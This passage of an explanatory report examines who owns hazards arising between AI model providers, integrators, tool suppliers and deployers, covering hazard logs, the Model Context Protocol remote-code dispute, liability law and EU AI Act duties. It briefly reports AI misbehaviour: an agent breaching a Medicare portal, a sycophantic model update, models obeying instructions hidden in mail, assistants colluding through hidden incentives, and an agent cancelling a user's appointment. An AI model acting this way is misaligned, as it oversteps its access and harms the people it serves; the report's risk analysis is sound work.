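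Harms across many users are hard for every party to detect before release, for different reasons. The provider can test many conversations and forecast rare behaviour, but its test users may be unlike the people at risk. The integrator can compare answers with memory on and off. The deployer can write test letters for the vulnerable customers it expects. After release, a provider can see a great deal in its own consumer product but less of what happens to its business customers' users. OpenAI, for example, noticed the sycophantic update within days. An integrator that sells to many companies may find patterns across them, as researchers did in pymetrics's hiring data, while one deployer may have a single case that looks like an ordinary complaint. A tool supplier normally sees only requests to its service, not the person at the other end.

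A company with several roles can combine the information from their columns. Travelers built its own voice assistant and uses it for its own customers, so it has information about both the design and the outcomes. Having several roles helps least with the last two rows, because other companies hold the missing information.

### Hazards that need pooled information

Some hazards stay hidden even if every party examines all its information. Once the price loop between the repair firm and the insurer has started, either company can see prices rising, but before release neither pricing rule looks dangerous on its own.

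Rare harms can go unnoticed in the same way. A deployer with 2,000 conversations may well see no case of a harm that occurs in 0.03% of conversations, but a hundred such deployers would together have about 60 cases, enough to reveal what the cases have in common. If they all use one model, its provider may already hold the conversations but lack the complaints that show which ones ended badly.

Pooling information can also matter after a single event. OpenAI's records showed what its agent had done to the Australian Medicare portal, while Services Australia ran the server and knew what data was on it. Neither could have assessed the whole incident until OpenAI told the agency about the breach.

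How much companies would have to share depends on the hazard. Finding the price loop requires only the two pricing rules. A count of suspected cases, with a short description of each, might be enough to find a rare harm. Repeated wrongful refusals of the same customer are harder to detect because each insurer's error rate looks normal, so someone would have to match individual customers across competing insurers.

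## How a hazard goes unrecorded between the parties

Neither the repair firm nor the insurer has logged the price loop between them, because neither knows about it. Other hazards go unlogged even though somebody noticed them. For example, an engineer at the payment company might write in an email that an AI assistant could send money to the wrong person, then drop the matter because customers are supposed to check their own payees.

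Finding an unseen hazard takes better analysis or pooled information, whereas a hazard that somebody has already seen needs a log entry and an owner for each control. After an accident, an investigator can tell which kind it was by looking for a support ticket, test note or email in which someone recognised the dangerous state beforehand.

H-014, the unmatched payee account, could go unrecorded as a whole because the payment company's documentation and the integrator's design may each record only half of it. Someone would have to read both to see the full hazard.

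### Four ways a known hazard stays out of the log

A hazard may lie outside the scope a party has declared. Suppose a tester at the payment company notices that AI assistants send orders without checking the payee. The company's log covers mistakes in carrying out orders, and the service carries out these orders correctly, so the tester has nowhere to record the problem. The UK Ministry of Defence's rule is to pass such a hazard to whoever is responsible and record having done so, but this would help only if the tester knew whom to tell. The EU code for model providers is similarly limited, since it covers systemic risks and not problems with one insurer's payments.

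Sometimes each party assumes that the other controls the hazard. The integrator realises that the assistant could pay a stranger, but believes the payment company compares names. The payment company believes its customers do that, so neither records the hazard. If either had recorded it and named the party responsible for comparing names, the mistake would have come out as soon as someone asked that party for a test result.

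A party may also agree that the behaviour occurs, and perhaps that it could do harm in some products, but close the report as expected behaviour because the part is working as designed. That may be correct about the part, but it doesn't establish that anyone controls the hazard in products that contain the part.

Finally, the system may change after staff write the log. Suppose the insurer closes H-014 once payments go only to accounts on file, and another team later adds the tool that copies bank details from mail into the file. That team finds nothing wrong with its tool, and nobody reopens H-014. The UK AI Security Institute made a similar mistake in its July 2026 test, when it kept relying on a judgement about internet access made for weaker models. Staff can guard against this by writing the conditions for closure into the entry, such as "bank details change only after staff telephone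 the customer", so that a later team can search for them.

### Assumptions of use in car engineering

Car makers buy chips and software from suppliers that don't know which vehicle a part will end up in. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers normally start with a function of a particular vehicle, such as braking. They analyse that function's hazards and derive safety requirements for the parts. A company that sells one chip for brakes, steering and airbags in many different cars cannot work this way.

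The standard therefore lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without a specific vehicle in mind. The supplier first assumes which safety requirements a vehicle would place on the part and what the rest of the vehicle will do. For example, it might assume that a separate circuit will put the brakes into a safe state if the chip stops responding. The supplier designs and tests the part against these assumptions and gives customers the assumptions in writing, usually in a safety manual.

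The integrator must then check each assumption against the real vehicle. If the vehicle has no such circuit, somebody has to analyse the effect of the mismatch. Unless the analysis shows that the vehicle still meets its safety goals, the integrator changes the vehicle or the supplier changes the part.

An assumption of use is a condition that the supplier of a part relies on and the integrator must check. Writing it down turns the supplier's belief about the integrator's controls into a task for the integrator.

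For the claims assistant, a list of assumptions might look like this:

| Supplier | Assumption of use | How the integrator checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Whoever sends an order has matched the account to the person owed | Look for this check in the scaffolding | Not met (H-014) |
| Customer database | Each request covers only records the task needs | Compare the assistant's access with the claimant's file | Not met |
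| Model provider | No text from a stranger can trigger a payment without a separate check | List the tools available while the model reads mail | Not met |
| Model provider | The integrator repeats its tests when the model version changes | Compare the version in use with the one in the last test report | Met until the next version |

### Where a general-purpose model fits

A general-purpose model resembles such a chip in that its maker sells it for use in products the maker cannot foresee. System cards and usage rules already contain some of what a safety manual would, but the resemblance is weaker in several other respects.

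A supplier can test a braking chip because the chip has a specified range of inputs and a required response to them. A model accepts any text, so nobody can specify the right output for every input. The provider can instead state how often the model behaves in a certain way, but that rate varies with the product, as the tests of hidden instructions showed. To make a useful promise about the rate, the provider would have to specify the tools, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

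The assumptions also have to be specific enough to check. An integrator could truthfully confirm that "a person oversees important decisions" even if that person approves 400 payments a day without reading them. "Staff phone the customer before any payment to a new account" is better, because an auditor can compare the payments with the call records.

A provider can also change a hosted model while the product is running, whereas a chip stays the same until somebody replaces it. The deployer can pin the model version, but only until the provider withdraws it. Car makers employ safety engineers who can work through a supplier's list, but an insurer that buys a finished assistant may have nobody who can.

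The method therefore suits the payment service and the customer database better than it suits the model. The integrator can check most assumptions about the service and the database by reading code and settings. The integrator can also check the limits on the model's actions, but has to test the model's behaviour in the finished product.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

In January 2026 the security company OX Security told Anthropic about a weakness in the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created. They disagreed largely over an assumption about how the protocol would be used.

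With the protocol's stdio option, the scaffolding runs a command from its configuration to start a tool's server program on the same computer. This is reasonable if only trusted engineers can write the configuration. If a product lets text from outsiders into the configuration, an outsider may be able to run programs on that computer.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, and estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. It lists ten affected products, three of them patched. OX blames Anthropic's official development kits, because developers who build on them inherit the vulnerability without knowing it. OX says that a restriction in the kits, such as a list of permitted commands, would protect every product built on them.

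Anthropic declined to change the design. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that the company called the behaviour "expected". *Ox Security Report*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, quotes a longer reply to OX, in which Anthropic described the behaviour as an explicit part of how these servers work and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

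Other companies responded similarly. According to flyingpenguin, LangChain, which makes software for building agents, said that application authors must check untrusted input. The makers of Cursor, a coding tool, said that users must approve changes to the configuration. Google's team for its Gemini command-line tool called it a known issue and planned no near-term fix. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* concludes that the risk "moved downstream, silently".

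The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* is a general document, not a reply to OX, but it explains the reasoning behind such answers. A malicious server can already run any code once the scaffolding has started it, so organisations that want to isolate servers must do so themselves. The policy does treat injection flaws in the official kits as vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about whether the fault lies in a kit that runs the command it receives or in a product that lets a stranger write the command.

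Six months before OX contacted Anthropic, Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, had pointed out that the protocol set no security requirements for installing local servers with one click, so "silently" is not entirely fair. The proposal, now final, requires the client software to show the user the exact command and get consent before running it. It also lists the remaining risks, including that users may approve a harmful command despite the warning. It is close to a good hazard log entry because it includes a hazard, a control, an owner and a residual risk. But it covers only one-click installation, while several of OX's cases involved products whose configuration an outsider could reach over the web without logging in.

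According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic also updated its security documentation after OX's first report to advise caution with stdio servers. The blog dismisses this as a change to a document, not the code. Under ISO 26262, a written condition can be a legitimate way for a supplier to handle a hazard, but "use with caution" gives an integrator nothing to check, unlike a condition such as "no text from users may reach the command."

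ARMO, another security company, disputes OX's description of the behaviour as a critical flaw. It points out that Jupyter, a widely used data analysis tool, has run commands from configuration files since about 2015 without anyone calling that a systemic vulnerability. The comparison defends the design well on a developer's own computer, but less well in products that expose their configuration to the internet.

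OX's best evidence is probably Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers had filtered the commands, as Anthropic's position would require, and OX still got past the filter. This suggests that leaving filtering to each integrator will produce uneven results, though one case doesn't prove that no filter can work. OX and ARMO both sell security products, and flyingpenguin's author promotes a gateway of his own, so all three have an interest in the argument.

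An insurer can log the hazard without deciding who is right. Its engineers need to find out whether the assistant uses stdio servers and who can change the configuration, and they can find both answers in the insurer's own system or its integrator's.

### What published risk registers record

The draft risk register in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* lists each risk under one element of a system, such as its tools, memory or access controls. Some entries involve several parts, but RISK-012 ("Cascading errors in multi-agent architectures") and RISK-014 ("Feedback loops and runaway agent behaviour") both describe agents inside one system. Others, such as RISK-006 ("Tool poisoning by malicious actors"), have a cause outside the organisation. None of these entries describes a hazard that arises because two companies each relied on the other.

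H-014 fits the register poorly. RISK-032 covers payments "outside predefined approval thresholds, roles, or authorisation limits", but the assistant's payment is within all its limits. RISK-004, "Weak tool authentication and authorisation controls", is a closer match, but filing the hazard there would suggest that the payment service is at fault and obscure the fact that the scaffolding lacks a check.

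The register's table of risks has columns for the element, its name, an identifier and a description, but none for an owner. Under the framework, developers should declare their system's risks and controls on a form, which a central team in the same organisation audits. The framework leaves risks from interactions between capabilities to a later assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after the organisation has applied its controls. The paper presents the register as a starting point, so an insurer could add entries and an owner column.

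The framework also has a filter that could remove integration hazards. In its example of a research assistant, 38 risks apply, but only 10 meet the company's thresholds of 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, so a hazard with the maximum impact and a likelihood of 3 would require no controls. The paper does give reasons for each risk's rating, so a reviewer could challenge the removal of a risk.

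*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, pays more attention to combinations. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness "in components or composition", and treats a system's risk as the product of component risks and their interactions. In one example, two shopping assistants "start recommending each other's vendors through hidden mutual incentives". The assistants could belong to different companies, though the example doesn't specify this. In another, a user asks an agent to plan an efficient day and it cancels a doctor's appointment. These examples explain how harm could arise but don't assign responsibility for any control.

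The NVIDIA framework comes with 10,796 records of test runs on the company's research assistant. These records are useful for studying how a failure spreads through a system, which a register can't show. But an insurer would still need to turn what it learned from them into entries for its own system and agree with its suppliers on who will maintain the controls.

### Tracing responsibility through provenance

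The Model Context Protocol project already has a limited shared record. Its Security Interest Group maintains a common view of how the protocol can be attacked and passes each confirmed problem to the project group responsible for it. This addresses ownership within the project but does not cover an insurer's payment rules.

A more ambitious proposal would trace each outcome back through every company involved. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, use "provenance" for a continuous record of how each component and party contributed to what a system did. They define the causal contribution of party *p* to a harm ω as

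κ = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ is the actual sequence of events and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. Any share left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or certification.

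Suppose a customer mistypes an account number and the AI assistant pays a stranger. Either the payment company or the integrator could have cut the chance of harm from 1 to nearly 0 by checking the payee, so each has a κ of about 1. If both could have foreseen the harm and institutions bear none of the responsibility, the two companies share it equally. If the payment company had no reason to expect orders from an AI system, the integrator bears all of the responsibility.

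The example also shows the main difficulty, which is that the method relies on judgements the companies would dispute. To calculate κ, someone must decide what the payment company would have done differently, and applying the formula means deciding what the company should have foreseen. Hu and colleagues accept that people have to make such judgements, and argue that it is better to record them openly than to leave them hidden.

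Their experiments support a narrower claim. Monitors trained on records of agents' runs in four benchmarks identified failing runs from their early steps much better than chance or an untrained language model did. In the web-browsing benchmark, for example, the monitor estimated a failure risk of 0.51 after a poorly aimed search about a quarter of the way through a run. An insurer could use such a warning to stop a claim before payment.

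Hu and colleagues only illustrate how a warning could lead to assigning responsibility. In their illustration, they attribute the poorly aimed search to the developer of the agent's add-on, who supposedly failed to limit what it retrieves. The monitor had detected only that runs with such searches often fail, which a vague user request or a weak model might also explain.

Another objection is that only large companies may be able to afford detailed records. Hu and colleagues reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than lack of capability does, so better records would speed adoption. But their conditions for deployment include testing every combination of components that might be active together, and twelve tools alone form 4,083 groups of two or more. A more practical condition is that each party gives the companies further down the chain a written statement of its obligations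 and when it will intervene. That statement could include the assumptions of use, so the companies would have them before anything went wrong.

### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract is a technical specification, not a legal agreement, that formalizes an assumption of use. It pairs a condition that one part of a system relies on with the result that part delivers when the condition holds. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such contracts for AI agents, with a probability attached to each guarantee.

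Their agent has three layers of checks. The first checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, the second checks whether the agent is certified for current conditions, and the third controls the action as it happens. Each layer's guarantee is the assumption the next one needs. For example, a caregiver sends a robot to three rooms. The plan passes the first layer, but the second blocks the visit to one room because a clinical procedure is under way there.

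If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three do so is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

even if their failures are related. Three layers at 99% give at least 97%. The bound weakens as parts are added, and with 100 parts at 99% it falls to zero, which is no assurance at all.

Bensalem and colleagues apply the contracts to layers of one system, but the same idea could apply across companies. The payment company's contract would assume that somebody has matched the payee and guarantee that the money reaches the chosen account. An engineer who compared the contracts would see that none of them guarantees the match, and so would find H-014 before the assistant paid anyone. The comparison needs no probabilities, so it may be the most useful part of the idea for an insurer.

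The evidence for the full architecture is mostly indirect. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, and scores were much lower for behaviour (30.4%) than for content (68.4%). They acknowledge that this result is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it. They also cite a separate system of contracts for agents, which detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is better evidence that contracts can reveal problems, though it comes from inside individual systems.

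The hardest problem is obtaining probabilities that remain true in use. Bensalem and colleagues list three unsolved problems: estimating the probabilities from runs that are not independent, keeping the contracts valid as conditions change, and extending them to several agents. A model provider would face all three if it tried to guarantee its model's behavior in an insurer's product. Contracts also cover only the conditions somebody thought to include, which was the weakness of the Ariane 5 specification.

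## What law and contracts say about who is responsible

The payment company can write down that it relies on its customers to check each payee, but that note doesn't oblige any customer to do so. Laws and commercial contracts can create that obligation, but they divide responsibility in different ways, partly because "responsibility" covers several separate things.

### Four ways to own a hazard

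A company that owns a hazard may have to analyse it by looking for it, describing it and recording it. It may have to control the hazard by building or running whatever lowers the risk. It may have the authority to accept the remaining risk and let the system run, or it may have to pay for the harm.

For H-014, the unmatched payee account, four parties could hold these roles. The insurer's contract might require the integrator to analyse every way the assistant can move money. The payment company may be the only party that can see the name on the receiving account, in which case it has the best control. The insurer's claims director decides whether the assistant may go live with some risk remaining. If a payment goes to a stranger, the insurer may still owe the customer £200 under the policy, and its own insurer may cover the loss.

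Dividing the roles causes trouble when one role depends on another. The director can't sensibly accept a risk that nobody has analysed, and the payment company has little reason to build a check if somebody else bears every loss. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU code requires large model providers to assign similar roles internally: risk ownership, oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance. That requirement applies within one company, so it doesn't settle how an integrator and a payment company divide responsibility between them.

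### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act also covers deployers and the providers of general-purpose AI models. For the claims assistant, the integrator is normally the system's provider and the insurer is the deployer, but an insurer that builds its own assistant is both.

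Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, EU law regulates the model and the agent under separate rules.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, reduce the risks it finds, and judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. One company is therefore responsible for all three tasks, while liability law determines who pays. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and report risks.

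The claims assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, whose list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, not claims for spoiled food. Nannini and colleagues describe the category more loosely and would count a customer-service agent as high-risk if it is part of insurance decisions. On the narrower reading, which follows the Act's wording, the main requirement is that customers know they are dealing with AI, and nobody would have a duty under the Act to look for H-014.

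It is also unclear where an AI system ends. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing for AI providers, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat several connected AI systems as one when deciding whether the whole is high-risk. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, adds that this covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by splitting one agent into several. But Slaughter and May finds no good guidance on where the system ends when AI connects to ordinary software, such as a payment service. That boundary limits which hazards the provider has to analyse.

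### What model providers must tell integrators

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems on them. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Its required contents include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input format and maximum input size, and the technical means needed to integrate it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most capable.

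In this documentation, the model provider could warn the integrator that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in mail. The provider would not mention H-014, because it doesn't know which payment service the insurer uses. Article 53 also doesn't require an integrator that discovers a dangerous combination to tell the model provider.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer buys its claims assistant from a software company and later uses it to assess applicants for health insurance, the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system that it did not design.

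In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which makes the original seller's duties in this situation more specific. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the seller to hand over technical documentation, allow targeted access for testing, and inform the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". The seller does not have these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A single sentence in the seller's terms may therefore leave the insurer to meet every duty without this information.

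The law firm Slaughter and May considers it something of a legal fiction to expect a user to take over duties that require knowledge or control of the system. It also asks whether merely using a system for a new purpose counts as changing its purpose. The firm advises providers, but a deployer would have the same questions.

The duty to disclose failure modes is the closest the Act comes to making companies share a hazard log, but its wording suits defects better than integration hazards. For example, a payment service that pays any valid account is working as designed, so an honest supplier could leave that behaviour off a list of failures.

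Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component used in it. The Omnibus added models to this list by name. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and help the provider will receive. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The Omnibus also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies.

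### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules include Article 25, so insurers cannot rely on it yet.

| Duty | Applies from | Already applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers give documentation to integrators (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Yes, for newer models |
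| Providers design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Providers add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content from older systems | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for AI systems had appeared by then, covering quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules.

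Guidance on the division of responsibility is also late. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Commission promised several sets of guidelines for 2026, including one on responsibilities along the value chain. It does not appear to have published that set by early December 2026. The Omnibus requires guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which cover suppliers and deployers, but gives no date.

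The EU divides supervision along the same lines as the duties. Its AI Office alone supervises most systems whose model and software come from the same company. If an integrator builds on another company's model, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the system. Both regulators, as well as both companies, could therefore overlook a hazard that arises between the model and the system.

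### A web service called while the agent runs

The requirement for written agreements works best when an integrator chooses its suppliers in advance, but agents may choose services while they run. Schnurr (2026) examines this case in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank.

In the scenario, one company sells a system of several agents, each with its own model. The agents call outside services, such as a search engine, for current information. Another company uses the system for a high-risk purpose, for example analysing job applications, and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It needs written agreements with its suppliers, but the only one it can easily get is with the company that sold it the agents. It may not know whose models the agents use.

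The search engine is an even harder case because its results can change what the agents do, yet it has no connection to the recruitment system until an agent sends a query. That query may not reveal that someone's job application depends on the answer. The exemption for open-source tools probably doesn't help, because free services seldom have an open-source licence. Read literally, the Act could require an agreement with a search company that doesn't know it is a supplier.

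The lack of an agreement also matters after an accident. Schnurr notes that the Act requires the provider to investigate serious incidents but places no separate duty on suppliers to help. Any such duty has to come from Article 25. The provider typically has no access to an outside service's logs. If the search engine returned false information about an applicant, the provider might be unable to find out why.

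Schnurr proposes that suppliers should have duties only if they have a direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system, covering that system. The model provider would then inform the company that sells the agents, which would inform the recruitment company. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but a supplier that knew of such a use and accepted it could not rely on those terms.

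This would be much more practical than requiring a search engine to investigate everyone who sends it a query. Schnurr also wants suppliers to announce changes unprompted, since customers can't ask about an update they haven't heard of. But each company in the chain would have to recognise which information matters to those further down, and Schnurr accepts that the Act contains little about duties between suppliers. Several CERRE members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported the work and would benefit from narrower duties for suppliers, although CERRE says these members aren't responsible for the work's contents.

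Schnurr wrote before the EU adopted the Omnibus, but the final text doesn't exempt services that an agent calls at runtime, so the problem remains. If Schnurr's proposal prevails, the search engine will have no obligations to the recruitment company, which will have to analyse alone what happens when search results are wrong or hostile. The company could avoid part of the problem by restricting its agents to services whose providers have signed an agreement.

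To do that, the company must first know what its agents connect to. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They find that an agent's legal position depends on where it operates, what it does and whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal design. The same software could bring few legal duties when used to answer questions about orders, but many when used to screen job applicants.

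The paper also concludes that some agents cannot lawfully be used for high-risk purposes. An agent's behaviour can drift as it stores memories or adapts to feedback, until it no longer matches what the provider assessed. If nobody can trace that drift, the agent cannot satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The Omnibus postponed these requirements without removing them, so the conclusion probably still holds for December 2027, although the paper dates from April 2026 and relies partly on draft standards.

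For the claims assistant, an inventory would list the payment service and the customers whose money it handles. It would not reveal H-014 unless somebody also checked the assumptions built into each connected system about the others.

### Who pays for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly settles who compensates an injured person, which the AI Act doesn't address. The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account the foreseeable effect of other products used with it.

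Suppose a company sells a home assistant that controls the heating, using another company's model and a weather service. One winter night the assistant requests the forecast for a town with the same name as the customer's, but in a warmer country, and turns the heating off. The pipes freeze and flood the house. The weather service gave the right forecast for the town in the request, so the defect may lie only in the assistant's design, which didn't include a check of the country. If so, the assistant's manufacturer pays for the damage.

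If the model was also defective and made the assistant defective, the model's maker is liable too. The homeowner can claim the whole loss from either company, and the two then settle their shares. A component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains the component, or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

These rules make the manufacturer of the assembled product, usually the integrator, responsible for many integration hazards. But a component can meet its maker's specification and still be defective, because the test is the safety people are entitled to expect. A model provider therefore could not avoid liability simply by promising very little.

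The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer whose £200 went to a stranger could not claim under it. Deployers can be liable under it only if they count as manufacturers or hold another listed role, such as importer. If an insurer built its own assistant and an automated letter caused psychological harm, a court might first have to decide whether the assistant was a product or only part of an insurance service.

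California took a narrower step with AB 316, a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a Californian customer sued over a misdirected payment, the insurer, the integrator and the model provider could not use that argument. Each could still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. The model provider might well succeed in arguing that it couldn't have foreseen how the insurer would pay claims. AB 316 creates no new duty to look for such hazards and doesn't set each company's share of liability.

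In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a case about a wrong answer from a deployer's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, and linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

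The tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a passenger should check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The claim succeeded even though the loss was purely financial, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

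Air Canada was the only company in the case and gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The decision therefore doesn't cover what a software supplier might owe the passenger or the airline. It also doesn't bind other courts, though its reasoning follows ordinary negligence law and other courts may well agree.

| Source | Where several parties contributed | What it leaves open |
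|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | The injured person can claim the whole loss from any liable company | The companies' shares; purely financial loss |
| AB 316 | None of them can blame the AI's autonomy | Who was at fault and by how much |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | The deployer answers for its chatbot's statements | Whether the deployer can recover money from a supplier |

All three apply after someone has been harmed. They give companies a reason to look for hazards, but the reason is weak when a company expects another to pay or when the losses are too small to sue over.

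### Singapore's guidance

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which gives companies guidance on what to arrange before any harm occurs. The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

The framework advises organisations to divide responsibilities among their own managers, engineers, security staff and users, and to agree on obligations with outside parties such as model developers and tool suppliers. Before switching the assistant on, an insurer following this advice would decide who checks the payee. It would also limit which tools the assistant can use and require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

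The framework is voluntary and gives injured customers no new legal claim. An organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for it under existing law, regardless of its agreements with suppliers. The guidance is also less useful to small insurers than to large ones, because a small insurer may have to accept a model provider's standard terms or go without the model.

### What model providers' terms assign to customers

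The mid-2025 versions of Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's services agreement both require the customer to evaluate whether the model's output suits the customer's purpose, including whether a person should review it. For the claims assistant, this gives the integrator or the insurer most of the work of analysing and controlling hazards. That is a reasonable starting point, since they know what the assistant does, but the terms don't require the provider to supply the facts they would need about the model.

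Both providers promise to defend customers against certain claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but they exclude claims that arise from combining the service with technology they did not supply. A claims assistant is such a combination. The promise wouldn't cover a misdirected payment anyway, because that has nothing to do with intellectual property.

Both sets of terms generally cap what either side can recover from the other at the fees from the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's agreement also requires customers to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims about the applications those customers build. Large customers may negotiate different terms, and providers revise the standard ones, so an insurer needs to read the version in its own contract.

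Anthropic's terms also require customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. An insurer might display that warning and still lose a case like Moffatt's. In that case, the tribunal thought a passenger could rely on the airline's own chatbot even though the correct policy was one click away. It is unclear whether an explicit warning would have changed the result.

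### Contracts and people who never signed them

A contract between two companies can change which of them ultimately bears a loss, but it normally can't take away the rights of an injured person who never agreed to it. The Product Liability Directive explicitly forbids companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people.

Suppose the flooded house costs €300,000 to repair, and a court finds the home assistant's manufacturer and the model provider equally at fault. The homeowner claims the full amount from the manufacturer, which would normally try to recover €150,000 from the model provider. If their contract caps such claims at one year's fees, and those fees were €20,000, the manufacturer recovers at most €20,000 and bears at least €280,000.

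The homeowner could instead claim the full €300,000 from the model provider. The cap would not protect the provider, because the homeowner never signed the contract. If the manufacturer had promised to cover claims about its product, the provider could then demand the money back from it. But if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, the provider would bear most or all of a loss that its terms had assigned to its customer.

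## Who should own an integration hazard

Owning a hazard here means looking for it before it does harm, recording it, and making sure the controls work, whoever pays for the damage. Somebody has to do this work, because a contract that decides which company pays for a flooded house doesn't make anyone check which town's forecast the heating assistant used. The owner doesn't have to build every control. For example, an insurer could own H-014, the unmatched payee account, while the payment company builds the check on account names.

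There are four main views about who should own an integration hazard: the integrator or deployer, the model provider, a separate party for each component, or all the companies jointly under a named lead.

### Principles for assigning duties

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an article in the law journal SCRIPTed, proposes four principles for dividing duties among the companies in an AI supply chain:

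- Control: the more a company controls the design or operation of the AI, the more responsibility it has for preventing harm.
- Foreseeability: a duty belongs with whoever can reasonably foresee the harm and prevent it.
- Benefit: a company that profits from AI should bear a matching share of responsibility for its effects.
- Capability: a duty should go to a company with the skill, access and resources to carry it out.

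The principles often point to different companies. In H-014, the integrator has control because it wrote the scaffolding that sends the payment order. The payment company has the most capability because it may be the only one that can see the name on the receiving account. The insurer benefits most because it no longer needs a clerk to make payments. All three could foresee that a customer might mistype an account number.

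For unclear cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect and can address it. This test narrows the possible owners of H-014 to the integrator and the payment company, but it doesn't determine which. Teichmann also concludes that these principles stop companies from evading responsibility by blaming one another. That seems too optimistic, because the principles have no order of priority. They are more useful for testing the premises of an argument than for settling a dispute.

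### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of opinion on the question. Its core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round.

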